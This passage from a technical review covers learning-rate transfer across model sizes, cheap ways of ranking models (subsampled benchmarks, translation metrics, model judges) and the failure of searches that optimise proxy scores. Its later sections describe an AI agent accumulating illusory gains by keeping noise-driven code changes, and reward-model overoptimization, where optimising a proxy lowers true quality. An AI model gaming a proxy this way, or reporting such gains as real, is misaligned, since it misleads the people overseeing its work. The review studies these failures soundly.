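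The best learning rate carried over more reliably in language models. With Adam, the best rate at width 128 was essentially the best at every larger width tested, up to 2,048, even though the loss kept improving with width. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that most of the fall in loss comes from changing the weights in a few directions, and that these changes are nearly the same at every width. Wider models make further progress in other directions, but this hardly affects the best rate. Muon spreads its progress over more directions, and its best rate at width 128 was noticeably worse than the best rate in wide models.

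Transfer can also depend on which examples the full score includes. In an experiment with small image classifiers, Ghosh and colleagues found that the best learning rate transferred almost perfectly when they measured loss on the easiest quarter of the images. On the hardest 5%, the best rate fell as the networks got wider. A rate tuned on average loss may therefore not suit a team that cares mostly about difficult cases.

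### What the proofs cover

*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2026) gives the first proof that the best learning rate approaches a nonzero value as width grows. The proof covers linear networks of any depth, whose layers only multiply and add, trained by gradient descent on the whole dataset at each step. The first and last layers keep their starting values throughout training.

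The proof works because the network's output after any fixed number of steps is a polynomial in the learning rate. Under muP, the polynomial's coefficients approach fixed values as width grows, so the curve of loss against learning rate approaches a fixed curve. If that curve has a single lowest point, the best learning rate approaches the rate at that point. Under the standard parameterisation, Hayou proves that the best learning rate after one step falls to zero as width grows.

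For one step on a single training example, the best learning rate under muP approaches 1/(Lk) as width grows, where L is the number of trainable layers and k is the average squared input. This limit does not depend on width, but doubling the number of layers halves it.

Hayou's theorem for longer training doesn't establish how quickly the best learning rate settles, so it doesn't prove that transfer is fast. His experiments suggest that the learning rate also transfers in nonlinear networks trained with Adam, which the proof doesn't cover.

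*Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (Sakai and Imaizumi, 2026) proves fast transfer for a simpler linear network with one trainable layer. The number of training steps T can grow with width, and under some conditions on the data, c/a shrinks in proportion to T/√n. Transfer is therefore fast if T grows more slowly than √n.

This is far slower than the growth in the number of steps in ordinary language-model training. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) points out that the number of steps grows as n² when training data grows in proportion to parameters. If the width quadruples, the number of steps goes up 16 times, while √n only doubles. Sakai and Imaizumi's proof also assumes that the small and large models train for the same number of steps, so it doesn't justify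 tuning on shorter runs.

They also give an example in which the best rate settles but transfer is not fast. If the training examples are all the same length and at right angles to one another, a and c both shrink as n^(−T), so c/a doesn't fall to zero. Slow transfer does little harm here because c itself soon becomes tiny.

The example also weakens Ghosh and colleagues' explanation of fast transfer. Sakai and Imaizumi note that in their network, every step makes all its progress in a single direction, whether or not transfer is fast. Concentrating progress in a few directions is therefore not enough to make transfer fast.

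### Longer training and deeper models

The muP rules adjust only for width, so the best learning rate still falls as runs get longer. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reports this decline for mixture-of-experts models whose best peak learning rate did carry over between widths.

Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, correct for this by multiplying the learning rate by √(B/D), where B is the factor by which the batch size grows and D is the factor by which the number of training tokens grows. With a fixed batch size, this is the inverse-square-root rule mentioned earlier. If the batch size grows by the same factor as the number of tokens, the learning rate stays the same.

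Under the correction, the number of steps multiplied by the square of the learning rate stays constant, so the extra data only makes training less noisy. Mlodozeniec and colleagues apply the same factor to weight decay and adjust how long Adam averages past gradients. They expect the correction to fail for very large batches, and tested it with only one dataset and one shape of learning-rate schedule.

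The best shape for the schedule can also change with training length. A separate experiment covered 4,842 schedules that divided training into 16 stages and either kept the learning rate constant or lowered it after each stage. Across five training lengths, the best schedule for a shorter run was never the first part of the best schedule for a longer one. Choosing the best option at each stage would therefore miss the best long schedule, another case of short-horizon bias.

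Depth needs its own correction. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) describes language models that grew wider and deeper together. Without a correction for depth, the best learning rate fell from 0.016 with 8 layers to 0.008 with 24. With the correction, it stayed between 0.014 and 0.016, and the best losses were about the same as without it.

In *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), a rate tuned on a 12-layer image model worked in wider models but not in a much deeper one. The researchers tuned the rate on one image collection and used it on another, which is a harder test than muP's developers designed it for.

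The small model also has to be large enough. *Tensor Programs V* reports that settings for language models generally carried over if the small model was at least 256 wide, had at least 4 layers, and trained for at least 5,000 steps. These are rough guidelines from the researchers' experiments. The best learning rate can still change at larger widths, as it did at width 8,192 in Ghosh and colleagues' artificial task.

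Some settings don't carry over even between models of suitable sizes. *Tensor Programs V* includes weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off units during training) among these because their best values depend on the amount of data as well as on model size. Weight decay may also need adjusting for the learning rate to carry over. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research in which muP's transfer worked mainly early in training unless weight decay changed too.

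The benefit of tuning can shrink in larger models even if the settings transfer reasonably well. Mlodozeniec and colleagues gave each type of layer its own settings in a model with 50 million parameters. A model with the best shared settings needed 2.3 times as much training to match it. When they copied both sets of settings to training with about 600 times the computation, the advantage fell to 1.32 times. They don't know whether imperfect transfer caused the decline or whether separate settings help large models less.

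### Errors on the steep side

The quadratic formula predicts the same increase in loss whether the learning rate is too high or too low by the same amount. Real loss curves are usually lopsided. Kalra and Barkeshli describe loss rising gradually below the best rate and sharply above it, where training becomes unstable. They plot the curves against the logarithm of the learning rate, which makes them more symmetrical but doesn't remove the instability.

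The best learning rate usually falls as models get deeper, as training runs get longer, or as models get wider under the standard parameterisation. The small model's best rate is then too high for the large one, so copying it puts the large model in the range where loss rises steeply with the learning rate.

In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization*, raising the learning rate from its best value to 0.020 without the depth correction increased the loss by 0.023 nats with 8 layers and 0.098 nats with 20. Part of the difference is probably because the deeper model's best rate was lower, so 0.020 was further above it.

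When loss rises faster above the best learning rate than below it, a rate slightly below the estimated best is safer. Suppose that an error of b doublings adds 0.1b² to the loss if the rate is too low and 0.9b² if it is too high, and that the true best rate is equally likely to be 0.3 doublings above or below the estimate. Using the estimate adds 0.045 to the loss on average. Lowering the rate by 0.24 doublings, or about 15%, reduces that average to 0.016.

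The curvature can also change with width, so a stable best rate doesn't guarantee a small transfer gap. Kalra and Barkeshli allow for this by letting h grow as n^γ. Since c is about h·b²/2, the ratio c/a then changes as n^κ, with

κ = α − 2β + γ.

As models get wider, the extra loss from an error in the setting shrinks relative to the loss gap if κ is negative and grows relative to it if κ is positive.

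They also measure how well a simple formula predicts the loss, and how much worse the best loss is than under other parameterisations. The second check is needed because a bad parameterisation could cause small and large models to have the same best rate by making both perform poorly.

For muP with a fixed number of training steps, κ was about −2.6, which is a good result. When training data grew in proportion to the number of parameters, κ was still negative for most parameterisations without weight decay, but rose to about zero as weight decay increased. Kalra and Barkeshli think the rule for scaling weight decay is wrong for these longer runs. Their models had up to about a billion parameters, and they trained each configuration only once.

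### Changing what stays fixed

More small runs give a better estimate of the small model's best setting, but they don't bring that setting any closer to the large model's. In the translation experiment, trying 64 settings on the small model didn't help under the standard parameterisation, while a search of the same size under muP found good settings for the large model. As the model grew, the standard parameterisation kept the learning rate fixed, while muP kept the size of each layer's effect on the network fixed.

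A small change can be enough to make the best setting carry over. Kalra and Barkeshli started with a version of the standard parameterisation that divides every learning rate by the width, and tested every combination of the four changes that turn it into muP. Most of the benefit came from one change, which was to stop dividing the embedding layer's learning rate by the width. This layer looks up a list of numbers for each token and doesn't add up signals across the width, so it doesn't need a lower rate in a wider model. With this change alone, the standard parameterisation matched muP on all three of their measures.

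Another approach is to fix the total size of each layer's weights, so that the learning rate directly sets the relative size of each update. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), the best learning rate changed by a factor of about 1.4 with this approach as models grew from 4 layers to 512, compared with about 3 for AdamW and 4 for a version of Muon.

The same approach can help when the candidates are datasets. Zhou and colleagues kept the number of passes over scarce text fixed when they shortened the training run. Wang and colleagues trained small models with very small learning rates, which brought the resulting dataset rankings closer to those from tuned large models.

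The earlier check, comparing several small model sizes, also works for settings. If the best setting changes steadily as the small models grow, copying it from the largest one tested is risky, and the team should look for a rule that keeps it constant across sizes or extrapolate the trend. muP allows a check that takes even less compute. With the same base settings, a wider model should do at least as well as a narrower one from early in training, and *Tensor Programs V* recommends this check for finding mistakes in the code.

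## Ranking finished models with fewer test items, automatic metrics or model judges

Testing a finished model can be expensive. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) reports that running one language model with 176 billion parameters through HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, took 4,200 GPU hours. To save money, testers ask fewer questions or replace human graders with an automatic metric or another model. Using a smaller random sample of questions adds only noise, but using a substitute grader also adds systematic error.

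### Too few questions

Suppose that model A would answer 82% of a very large benchmark correctly and model B 80%, and that a tester gives each its own random sample of n questions. A score with true value p has variance p(1 − p)/n. The two samples are independent, so the variances add, and the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of

√[(0.82 × 0.18 + 0.80 × 0.20)/n] ≈ 0.555/√n.

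With 100 questions each, the standard deviation of the score difference is 5.5 points. A's true lead of 2 points is only 0.36 standard deviations, so A scores higher about 64% of the time. With 1,000 questions each, the standard deviation is 1.75 points and A scores higher about 87% of the time.

Giving both models the same questions helps because models tend to fail on the same hard ones, and an unusually hard sample then lowers both scores. Only the questions that exactly one model gets right affect the difference. If A alone is right on a share a of the questions and B alone on a share c, the variance of the difference is

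[a + c − (a − c)²]/n.

If model A is right and model B wrong on 6% of questions, and the reverse is true on 4%, A comes out ahead 74% of the time on 100 shared questions and 98% of the time on 1,000. Testing both models on the same questions takes about a third as many questions per model as testing them on separate samples with the same precision.

Finding the best of many models is harder. If model A has ten rivals that each score 80%, and every pair of models differs on about 10% of the questions, A comes first 29% of the time on 100 shared questions and 87% on 1,000. Heineman and colleagues measure noise by comparing a model's last few checkpoints, but this doesn't reveal error from the choice of questions, because every checkpoint answers the same ones.

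### Predicting the full score from a few questions

Testers often already have many older models' answers to every question in a benchmark. Benchmark prediction uses these answers to estimate a new model's full score from a few questions. The tester picks the questions, learns from the older models how results on them relate to the full score, and applies that relationship to the new model's results.

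In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) did this with 100 of the 14,000 questions in the general-knowledge test MMLU, and their average error was under 2 points. For a model that scores 80%, the score on 100 random questions would be off by about 3.2 points on average, so prediction helps, but an error of 2 points is still as large as A's lead over B.

Zhang and colleagues compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results for at least 84 models. New models answered only 50 questions. In one test, they chose the older models at random from the whole set, so the new models were similar to them. In the other test, the older models were the weakest half and the new models were the best 30%, which is closer to what happens when a lab tests its latest model. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

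| Method | New models similar to the older ones | New models stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 50 random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on 50 random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random sets | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| GP-IRT, from *tinyBenchmarks* | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 |

When the models were similar, a regression on random questions did better than most methods that choose their questions carefully, such as GP-IRT, which groups similar questions and estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability. But when the new models were stronger, the regression's error with 50 questions was 13.6 points, about three times the plain average's 4.6. With 200 questions, the plain average's error fell to 2.0 points, but the regression's fell only to 11.1 because most of it was systematic.

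Suppose, for example, that half of a benchmark is easy and half is so hard that every older model fails all of it. The hard questions don't help tell the older models apart, so the regression ignores them and predicts an overall score equal to half the score on the easy questions. One new model gets 95% of the easy half and 60% of the hard half, for a true score of 77.5%. Another gets 97% and 20%, for 58.5%. The regression predicts 47.5% for the first and 48.5% for the second, so it picks the wrong model, and the regret is 19 points. A plain average over randomly chosen questions doesn't have this bias.

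Real benchmarks are less extreme, but Zhang and colleagues also found that the error depended on how similar the models were. For nearly every method except the plain average, the error tended to be larger when the new model and the older models got different questions right.

AIPW, short for augmented inverse propensity weighting, limits the damage. It predicts the new model's result on each question from the older models' results, and then uses the questions that the new model has answered to correct the prediction. If n of the N questions have answers, the estimate is

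average score on the n questions + (1 − n/N) × (average prediction on the other questions − average prediction on the n questions).

With augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), the error cancels if the predictions are all too low by the same amount. Bad predictions make the estimate noisier but hardly bias it. When the new models were stronger, AIPW beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, though its advantage almost disappeared with 200 questions.

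Zhang and colleagues also conclude that a plain average beats every other method if it gets twice as many questions. Their average errors support this only for stronger models, where the plain average has an error of 3.1 points with 100 random questions and the best method with 50 has an error of 4.0. For similar models, the plain average does worse, with an error of 3.3 points compared with 2.7.

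*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) repeated the test on seven benchmarks, using a tenth of the questions. Again, every prediction method except AIPW did worse than a plain average when the older models were weaker than the new ones. Methods continue to improve in other ways. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) presents a method that can learn from older models even when they answered different questions.

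### Translation metrics and weak outliers

Tasks without a single right answer, such as translation, usually require human graders for the full evaluation. Researchers have long used automatic metrics instead. The best known is BLEU, which measures how many of a translation's short word sequences also appear in a human translation of the same text.

WMT, an annual machine-translation conference, used to judge metrics by their Pearson correlation with human scores. In 2019 its organisers found correlations as high as 0.9 across all systems. But for 7 of 18 language pairs, the correlation fell towards zero or below when they kept only the four best systems.

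Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, showed how much the high correlations owed to a few outliers. They counted a system as an outlier if its human score s was far from the median:

|s − median| / (1.483 × median distance from the median) > 2.5.

The table shows the correlations for translation from English to German, where 2 of the 22 systems were outliers.

| Metric | All 22 systems | Without the outliers |
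|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |

YiSi-2, which compares a translation with the original text, correctly gave one terrible system a low score, but its scores had no linear relationship with quality among the other 20 systems. An outlier can also make a metric look worse than it is. For English to Russian, YiSi-2 gave a bad system a very high score, and removing that system changed the correlation from −0.77 to 0.13.

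The low correlations among the best systems are weaker evidence against the metrics. Mathur and colleagues calculated the correlation for every group of four neighbouring systems in the human ranking, and it varied widely at all levels of quality. For German to English, BLEU's correlation was about −1 for the top four systems and about 1 for those ranked second to fifth, even though the two groups share three systems. With so few systems and such similar scores, noise and range restriction can produce almost any correlation.

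They also checked the decisions researchers make with metrics. When two systems' BLEU scores differed by a statistically significant margin of up to 3 points, human graders found no significant difference between the systems more than half the time. Using several metrics would not fully solve the problem, because all five metrics they compared made over half of their errors on the same pairs.

WMT has since changed its human scores, which now come from experts who mark individual errors in each translation. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) describes how WMT also replaced Pearson correlation with pairwise accuracy, another name for decision accuracy, because outliers distort pairwise accuracy less. A later version, soft pairwise accuracy, compares the confidence that the human scores and the metric each give to one system being better than the other, which *TASER* (2025) explains takes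 account of uncertainty in the ranking. If the human scores give 60% confidence that system A is better and the metric gives 45%, ordinary pairwise accuracy counts an error, while the soft version gives 1 − |0.60 − 0.45| = 0.85.

Lavie and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, report that large language models rank whole systems well, but that older metrics that use a reference translation score individual passages better.

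### Judges that know less than the models they grade

A language model can also act as a judge, by marking answers or choosing the better of two. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge can exactly reverse the ranking of models that are better than the judge.

Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and scores other models by how often their answers match its own. Model A is right on all of those questions and on half of the rest, so its true score is 90%. The judge also gives it 90%, because they disagree only on the 10% of questions that A gets right and the judge gets wrong. Model B is right on every question, but the judge gives it only 80% because they disagree on 20% of them. Once a model is right on every question the judge gets right, each additional correct answer lowers the score the judge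 gives it.

Real models don't overlap this neatly, but the problem can still be serious. When Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B, which scores 79% on MMLU, to judge the top ten models in a public MMLU ranking as of July 2024, the models' order changed a great deal.

Agreement with human graders is therefore a poor guide to whether a judge can pick the best model. A judge that agrees with them on a share r of a model's answers can still score that model up to 1 − r too high or too low. In the worst case, it can reliably rank two models only if their human-graded scores differ by more than 2(1 − r), the 2ε limit from the first section. With 85% agreement, that is 30 points.

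### Correcting a judge with human labels

A small set of human labels can remove a judge's systematic error. In a method called prediction-powered inference, the judge marks a large number of a model's answers, and people mark a small random sample that the judge has also marked. The estimate is

judge's average on the answers without labels + average of (human mark − judge's mark) on the labelled answers.

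Suppose the judge passes 78% of 10,000 unlabelled answers. On another 200 answers, people pass 70% and the judge passes 76%. The judge's pass rate is 6 points too high on those 200, so we subtract 6 points from 78% and estimate that people would pass 72% of the 10,000. The tester has to repeat this for every model because the judge's error may differ between models.

The correction has sampling error of its own, and more verdicts from the judge cannot reduce it. An improved version of the method multiplies the judge's marks by a weight that depends on how well they track the human ones. With the best weight, the estimate is never noisier than one from the human labels alone. If ρ is the correlation between the human marks and the judge's marks for one model's answers, the judge makes each human label worth at most

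1/(1 − ρ²)

labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better when the labelled answers are a random sample and both sets of marks are pass or fail.

They then show that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge is right at least half the time but is wrong about the model's answers at least as often as the model fails the task. The judge can therefore at most double the value of the human labels, however many answers it grades.

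Suppose a model fails on 10% of questions and the judge is wrong about 10% of its answers. In the best case, the judge catches every failure, and all its errors are false alarms. It rejects 20% of the answers, but only half of those are real failures. This gives ρ² = 0.44, so adding the judge makes 100 human labels as informative as at most 180 labels alone. If the judge instead misses every failure and has no false alarms, it passes every answer and still agrees with people 90% of the time, but it saves no labels.

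Dorner and colleagues tested model judges on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers. The judges' pass-or-fail marks doubled the value of the labels only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MMLU the gain was often far smaller. Letting the judges give probabilities instead of a pass or fail helped slightly.

These judges are now old, but replacing both the judge and the model it judges with stronger ones doesn't remove the limit, because the limit depends on how the two compare. A judge can save much more when judging is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from 2 to 8.

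*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applies the same correction to the difference between two translation systems. The share of human labels saved is approximately the squared correlation between the human and automatic score differences. With a correlation of 0.63, a tester needs about 40% fewer labels for the same precision. In tests on six WMT datasets, having people score both systems' translations of the same texts generally worked better, for the same reason that shared questions help.

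### Whether current judges can separate the strongest models

Model judges still often disagree with people about which models are best. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two anonymous models. Five judges compared the same 4,000 pairs of answers from nine models, with each pair shown in both orders. The table compares their rankings with the human one. The last column covers the 23 pairs of models for which the human votes had a clear winner.

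| Judge | Kendall's tau | Clear winners that matched the human choice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 7 of 14 |
| Majority of the five | 0.78 | 20 of 21 |

The two larger Claude models agreed with the voters less often than the cheaper Haiku did. Their verdicts were not necessarily worse, because voters can prefer a wrong answer. But Haiku would have been the better judge for finding out which model people prefer.

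More verdicts would not have made the weaker judges reliable. With up to 100 verdicts per pair of models, Opus's verdicts did not settle on the human choice for 8 of the 23 pairs, and Luna's did not for 16. Haiku needed only 25 verdicts to match the human choice for 22 of the pairs, which was often fewer than the number of human votes needed.

A second judge is a weak check as well. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs, including the one that both got wrong. In an Arena analysis that Han and Kim cite, when twelve judges all chose the same answer, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Part of the disagreement is probably noise, because each comparison has only one human vote. But judges are also biased. Arena (2026), the organisation that runs Chatbot Arena, found that they prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do.

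Han and Kim's results for nine models don't test ranking among the very best. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, Kargi and Salinas (2026) had eight judges score answers from 55 models on a scale of 1 to 10. The typical difference in score was about 1.54 between a model from the top quarter and one from the bottom quarter, but only 0.61 between two models from the top quarter. A small bias could therefore change the result more easily when both models are strong.

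Kargi and Salinas also cite Arena-Hard, a benchmark that measures how often a model beats a fixed opponent. Changing the judge lowered Gemini 2.5's win rate from 79% to 49% and moved it from second place to eighth. The reported margins of error were at most 2.5 points because they included only sampling noise, not the judge's bias.

Some judges do separate leading models. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), people and GPT-5.6 Sol graded four frontier models' answers to questions about obscure facts. The human scores were 44.5, 40.4, 36.8 and 35.2, and the judge's were 45.8, 41.9, 38.8 and 36.1. The judge's scores were too high by similar amounts for all four models, so the order stayed the same. The excess was largest for its own answers, at 2.0 points, compared with an average of 1.3 for the other three.

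How well a judge works also depends on whose answers it grades. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, found a rank correlation of 0.76 between the judge's marks and human marks on 30 answers written by people, but only 0.49 on 15 written by models. With so few answers the gap could be chance, but anyone testing a judge should use answers from the candidates it will rank.

### When models differ widely

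Judges are much more reliable when the candidates are further apart. In Kargi and Salinas's study, rank correlations between the judge and human rankings of the 55 models ranged from 0.87 to 0.98. Even at 0.98, a model's judge rank and human rank typically differ by three or four places, which is enough to change the winner.

A judge trained on human votes can do better than a general-purpose model. In July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, which ranks new models with a judge trained on millions of Chatbot Arena votes. To test it, Arena trained a judge on votes up to the end of April 2026 and used it to rank more than 40 models released later. Its ranking had a rank correlation above 0.98 with the live human ranking. AutoEval chose the better of two models more than 90% of the time when their scores were more than 10 points apart, and every time when the gap was more than 15 points. On the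 usual scale for such scores, a 15-point lead means winning about 52% of votes, so AutoEval can detect fairly small differences.

When two models are within 5 points of each other, the human votes can't separate them either. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang et al., 2026) found that removing 0.003% of the votes, chosen for their influence, can change which model ranks first on Chatbot Arena. If a judge picks a different winner from such a close group, the regret is small.

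## Search that optimises the cheap score itself

In many searches, people or programs create new candidates to raise the cheap score, rather than choosing from a fixed list. They change a design, keep the change if the score goes up, and repeat. The cheap score's correlation is usually measured on existing designs, and the new ones can soon be very different from those.

Suppose a design is a single number x between 0 and 10, and its full score is 10x − x², which peaks at 25 when x is 5. An engineer has tested designs spread evenly between 0 and 4. The straight line that best fits their scores is 6x + 2.7, and over that range its correlation with the full score is 0.985. If the engineer uses the line to choose among the tested designs, they pick x = 4, which has a full score of 24 and a regret of 1. A program that searches the whole range for the highest predicted score returns x = 10. The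 predicted score there is 62.7, but the full score is zero and the regret is 25.

Even where the correlation still holds, a search tends to collect candidates whose cheap scores are too high. This is the optimizer's curse again, on a larger scale. A program that scores a million variants is far more likely to come across a rare, large error than someone choosing from a list of 50.

### Predictors with a low average error

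Engineers often train a neural network to predict the scores of designs, then use gradient ascent to adjust a design step by step in whichever direction raises the prediction fastest. Tan, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank*, tested whether more accurate predictors lead to better designs. They trained five kinds of predictor eight times each and measured their errors on high-scoring designs left out of training. They then ran a search with each predictor and recorded the full score of the best design found.

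The table shows the rank correlation between a predictor's quality and the result of the search. A value of 1 would mean that better predictors always led to better designs. The last column uses top-k overlap, averaged over every possible k, as the measure of predictor quality.

| Task | Judged by mean squared error | Judged by average top-k overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Ant-like robot | 0.16 | 0.26 |
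| D'Kitty, a four-legged robot | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Superconducting material | −0.12 | 0.10 |
| DNA sequence, 8 letters | −0.24 | 0.52 |
| DNA sequence, 10 letters | −0.57 | −0.09 |

Mean squared error counts all errors, whether or not they affect the search. A large error does no harm if it is the same for every design. The straight line in the example above has a typical error of only 1.2 points on the tested designs, but it puts every design beyond x = 5 in the wrong order.

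Overlap was the better guide on all five tasks, but still a weak one on three. The 40 predictors come from only five methods, so these correlations are less certain than they would be with 40 independent predictors.

Tan and colleagues then trained predictors to put designs in the right order instead of predicting their scores. Their best version had an average rank of 2.2 among 22 methods, compared with 5.9 for the best existing method. But learning to rank does not by itself stop a search from ending with a worse design than one already in the training data. On the Ant task, the training data included a design that scored 0.565, yet the best design from gradient ascent on an ordinary predictor averaged 0.273. Switching that predictor to a ranking loss raised the result to 0.280. The full method, which also builds its training lists differently, reached 0.949, so most of the improvement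 on this task must have come from something other than the loss.

### An exact test with genetic circuits

A search can give a bad result because of the cheap score or because of the search itself. Flynn separated the two by scoring all 21,362 genetic circuits, which identified the circuit with the best cheap score. The circuits use gates from five published libraries, measured in two species of bacteria and in yeast. The average normalised regret of 0.37 mentioned earlier covers 72 cases, each combining a library, a type of circuit and a full evaluation. Regret was at least 0.5 in 25 of them and zero in only 6.

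Regret depended heavily on what the full evaluation measured. In one yeast library, mean regret was 0.113 for cytometry quality (how clearly a circuit's "on" and "off" states differ across individual cells) and 0.801 for growth burden (how much the circuit slows the cell's growth). Across all the libraries, the design with the best cheap score typically beat about 93% of designs on cytometry quality but only 55% on growth burden, which is hardly better than a random pick.

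Flynn then ran two kinds of search program in 16 set-ups, with 30 runs of each, and judged the results by growth burden. The designs the programs returned had between 0.79 and 3.25 times the regret of the design with the highest cheap score. A search that comes close to the highest cheap score can therefore return a worse design than one that reaches it.

A matched control shows that searching harder is not harmful in itself. Language models proposed yeast circuits, and Flynn kept those with the highest cheap scores. As search increased, the normalised regret for growth burden rose from 0.558 to 0.674, but the same selected circuits' regret for the separation between the "on" and "off" states fell from 0.313 to 0.199.

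Both trends arose because more search brought the selected circuits closer to the exact cheap winner, whose regret is 0.771 for growth burden and zero for separation. An advance estimate of the cheap winner's regret therefore roughly predicts the regret that a longer search will approach. Flynn confirmed that a pilot containing only designs with high cheap scores underestimates the cheap winner's regret.

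The cheap score is also harder to correct on designs that a search has returned. Flynn trained a model to predict the difference between the cheap score and cytometry quality. On randomly chosen designs, the model explained between 52% and 97% of the variation in that difference, depending on the library. On designs returned by the search programs, it explained a median of 21%.

The full scores are also simulated, and the cheap simulator leaves out growth burden. Across gates, the rank correlation between the cheap score and growth burden ranges from −0.26 to 0.26, so the regret of 0.801 comes mainly from leaving out growth burden, not from a rougher simulation of the same property.

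The size of the regret also depends on which designs the search allows. Flynn scored each set of gates in only one order, although changing the order can change the circuit's behaviour. When he scored every order for two groups of circuits, regret stayed above zero in all eight comparisons but changed by an average of 0.27. The largest regret in the study fell from 0.999 to 0.123.

### Language models and agents as searchers

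Flynn also tested letting language models see the cheap scores of their earlier designs and try to improve on them. Over five rounds, mean regret rose from 0.60 to 0.74. When the models proposed designs without this feedback and Flynn took the one with the highest cheap score, regret did not rise in the same way, but it started at about 0.9, which left little room for an increase. Each average in these tests covers only nine or ten runs.

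A more capable model can lead to a worse outcome because it is better at finding the candidate with the best cheap score. Claude Opus 4.5 found that candidate in 86% of its runs, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 60%. Opus's average regret was 0.05 higher, a small and barely statistically significant difference.

The same reasoning applies to an AI agent that edits training code and keeps every change that improves a short run. If it tries 100 changes that make no real difference and tests each one with new runs, about half will appear to help, by an average of 0.8 standard deviations of the noise. The agent's recorded gains will add up to about 40 standard deviations, although the true gain is zero.

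Rerunning the final code with new seeds would reveal this mistake, but it would not reveal a change that helps short runs and harms long ones. For example, an agent that judged the code after only a few steps would tend to set the learning rate too low, because of short-horizon bias.

### Reward models

Developers often train language models to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. The reward model is a cheap evaluation because it replaces human judgement. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far answers can be optimised against a reward model before they get worse. Enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters for the full scores. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preference labels and then optimised answers against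 the smaller models.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. They measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for best-of-n sampling is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in full score closely followed

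best-of-n: d(α − βd),

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d),

where α and β depend on the small reward model. The full score rises at first and then falls, even though the small model's score keeps rising.

For best-of-n sampling, the formula peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would be at d = 2.5, which corresponds to sampling about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

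Under best-of-n sampling, drawing more answers from the same, unchanged language model is enough to make the winner's full score fall. In the normal model, the winner's expected full score always rises with the number of answers, so these reward models must have errors of another kind. Gao and colleagues suspect that the highest-scoring answers are unlike those the reward models were trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model might also favour answers that are far too long. Heavy-tailed errors can also cancel the gain from drawing more answers.

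Larger reward models and more training data delayed the decline, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons between answers did little better than chance. Using a larger language model hardly changed the distance at which the full score peaked. Penalising the KL divergence during reinforcement learning had the same effect as stopping earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

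They also calculated how much the final full score increases if new preferences are collected and the reward model is retrained during the search. If k rounds each cover an equal part of the distance d, and α and β stay the same, the increase is βd·ln k. Retraining reduces the errors that grow as answers become less like the training data, but not the ordinary noise that lowers α.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same rise and fall in *direct alignment* methods, which train a language model on people's preferences in a single step, without a separate reward model. GPT-4 judged the answers. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the exact formula matters less than the rise and fall.

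Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. They assume that the full scores of answers are independent and normal, with standard deviation σ. A set of M comparisons includes at most 2M answers, and nothing in it helps to choose among the others. Even a perfect reward model therefore cannot raise the expected full score by more than

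σ√(2 ln(1 + 2M)).

The limit is lower if only some of those answers suit a given question. It grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by 37%, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. The gain is also at most σ√(2K), where K is the KL divergence, so K should grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data.

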